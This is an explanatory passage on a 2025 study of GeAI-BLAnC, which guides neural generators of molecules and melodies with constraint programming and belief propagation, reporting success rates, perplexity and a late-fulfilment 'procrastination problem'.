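*Constrained Sequential Inference in Machine Learning Using Constraint Programming* (Manibod, Saikali and Pesant, 2025) gives the clearest measurements of the downsides of adding a new rule. It tests a system called GeAI-BLAnC on molecules and music. The system uses constraint programming, which describes a problem as a set of variables, the values each may take, and the constraints between them. A solver then removes values that cannot be part of a solution. GeAI-BLAnC's solver also uses belief propagation, which passes messages between variables and constraints to estimate the share of solutions in which a variable takes each value.

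At each step, the system holds the symbols already written fixed and gives the solver the network's probabilities for the next one. The solver combines these with its own estimates, and the system picks the next symbol from the result. A weight w, applied as an exponent to the network's probabilities, controls the network's influence.

In the two-step tagging example, where A must be followed by C, A has one legal continuation and B has two. The solver would multiply the tagger's 0.6 for A by 1 and its 0.4 for B by 2, which gives 0.43 and 0.57 after rescaling. Exact conditioning gives 0.13 and 0.87. The solver moves the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, because it counts the legal continuations without weighting them by the probabilities the network would assign.

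For the chemistry test, the researchers used a language model trained on 480 million molecules written as strings of symbols. They tried to generate molecules of 40 tokens with a molecular weight between 200 and 275 daltons, a range that few molecules of that length fall within. They made 100 attempts with each method. Perplexity measures how unlikely an output is under the model, so a low value means a typical molecule.

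| Method | Success | Perplexity | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 7% | 5.30 | 1.2 |
| Solver alone, with backtracking | 100% | 1,236.71 | 125.4 |
| Network, illegal values removed | 18% | 13.50 | 25.2 |
| Network and belief propagation, w = 0.5 | 82% | 17.30 | 70.8 |
| Network and belief propagation, w = 1 | 92% | 8.35 | 67.2 |
| Network and belief propagation, w = 1.5 | 72% | 8.14 | 63.6 |

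Removing illegal values was not enough, because the solver's checks do not ensure that the molecule can still be completed. With belief propagation, most attempts avoided these dead ends, but 8 percent still failed. The system never changes an earlier token, so it cannot guarantee success. Manibod and colleagues suggest adding beam search.

Applying the rule reduced fidelity, raising perplexity from 5.30 to 8.35. Some of this increase must be due to the rule itself, since 93 percent of the molecules the network generated without it were invalid or had the wrong weight. Generation also took 56 times as long.

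The music test used a transformer that writes eight-bar melodies to given chords. The new rule required every bar in a span to have a different number of notes. In the test collection, 19 percent of the melodies satisfied this rule over the first four bars and fewer than 0.2 percent over all eight. The system satisfied the rule every time. The researchers measured how much the rhythms of individual bars differed from those in the collection, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The difference grew from 0.203 with four bars to 0.367 with eight, compared with 0.99 for a solver without the network.

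The melodies also had a fault that these averages don't show. The network's preferences dominated until late in the span, when the system had to fit in extra notes to make the counts differ. Between 27 and 43 percent of bars ended with the start of a new note, compared with 4 percent in the collection. The group calls this the procrastination problem, and Collura's method addresses the same difficulty by raising scores as the deadline approaches.

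Manibod and colleagues reduced it by lowering w steadily, to about 0.7 halfway through the melody. The share of bars with a late note fell to between 23 and 32 percent, still far above 4 percent, but the difference in rhythm rose from 0.367 to 0.403 for the eight-bar rule. When a different rule required every note of the scale to appear, the missing notes likewise piled up at the end, and lowering w spread them out. Pitch ranges became closer to those in the collection, but the share of notes that fit the chords moved further from the collection's.

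It is hard to tell how much of the difference in rhythm the method causes. The researchers do not report the same measure for the network without the rule, and even melodies written by people would differ from the collection if they had to satisfy the rule. The fairest comparison would be with melodies in the collection that satisfy it, but for eight bars, at most six of the 3,150 melodies in the test set do.

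If the training melodies resemble the test ones, fewer than 50 of the 23,800 satisfy the eight-bar rule, which is too few for the network to learn it from. A penalty such as the global loss could still teach the rule, because the network would generate its own examples. Pesant and others had earlier fine-tuned networks with rewards from this kind of solver, but the 2025 experiments do not compare the two approaches.
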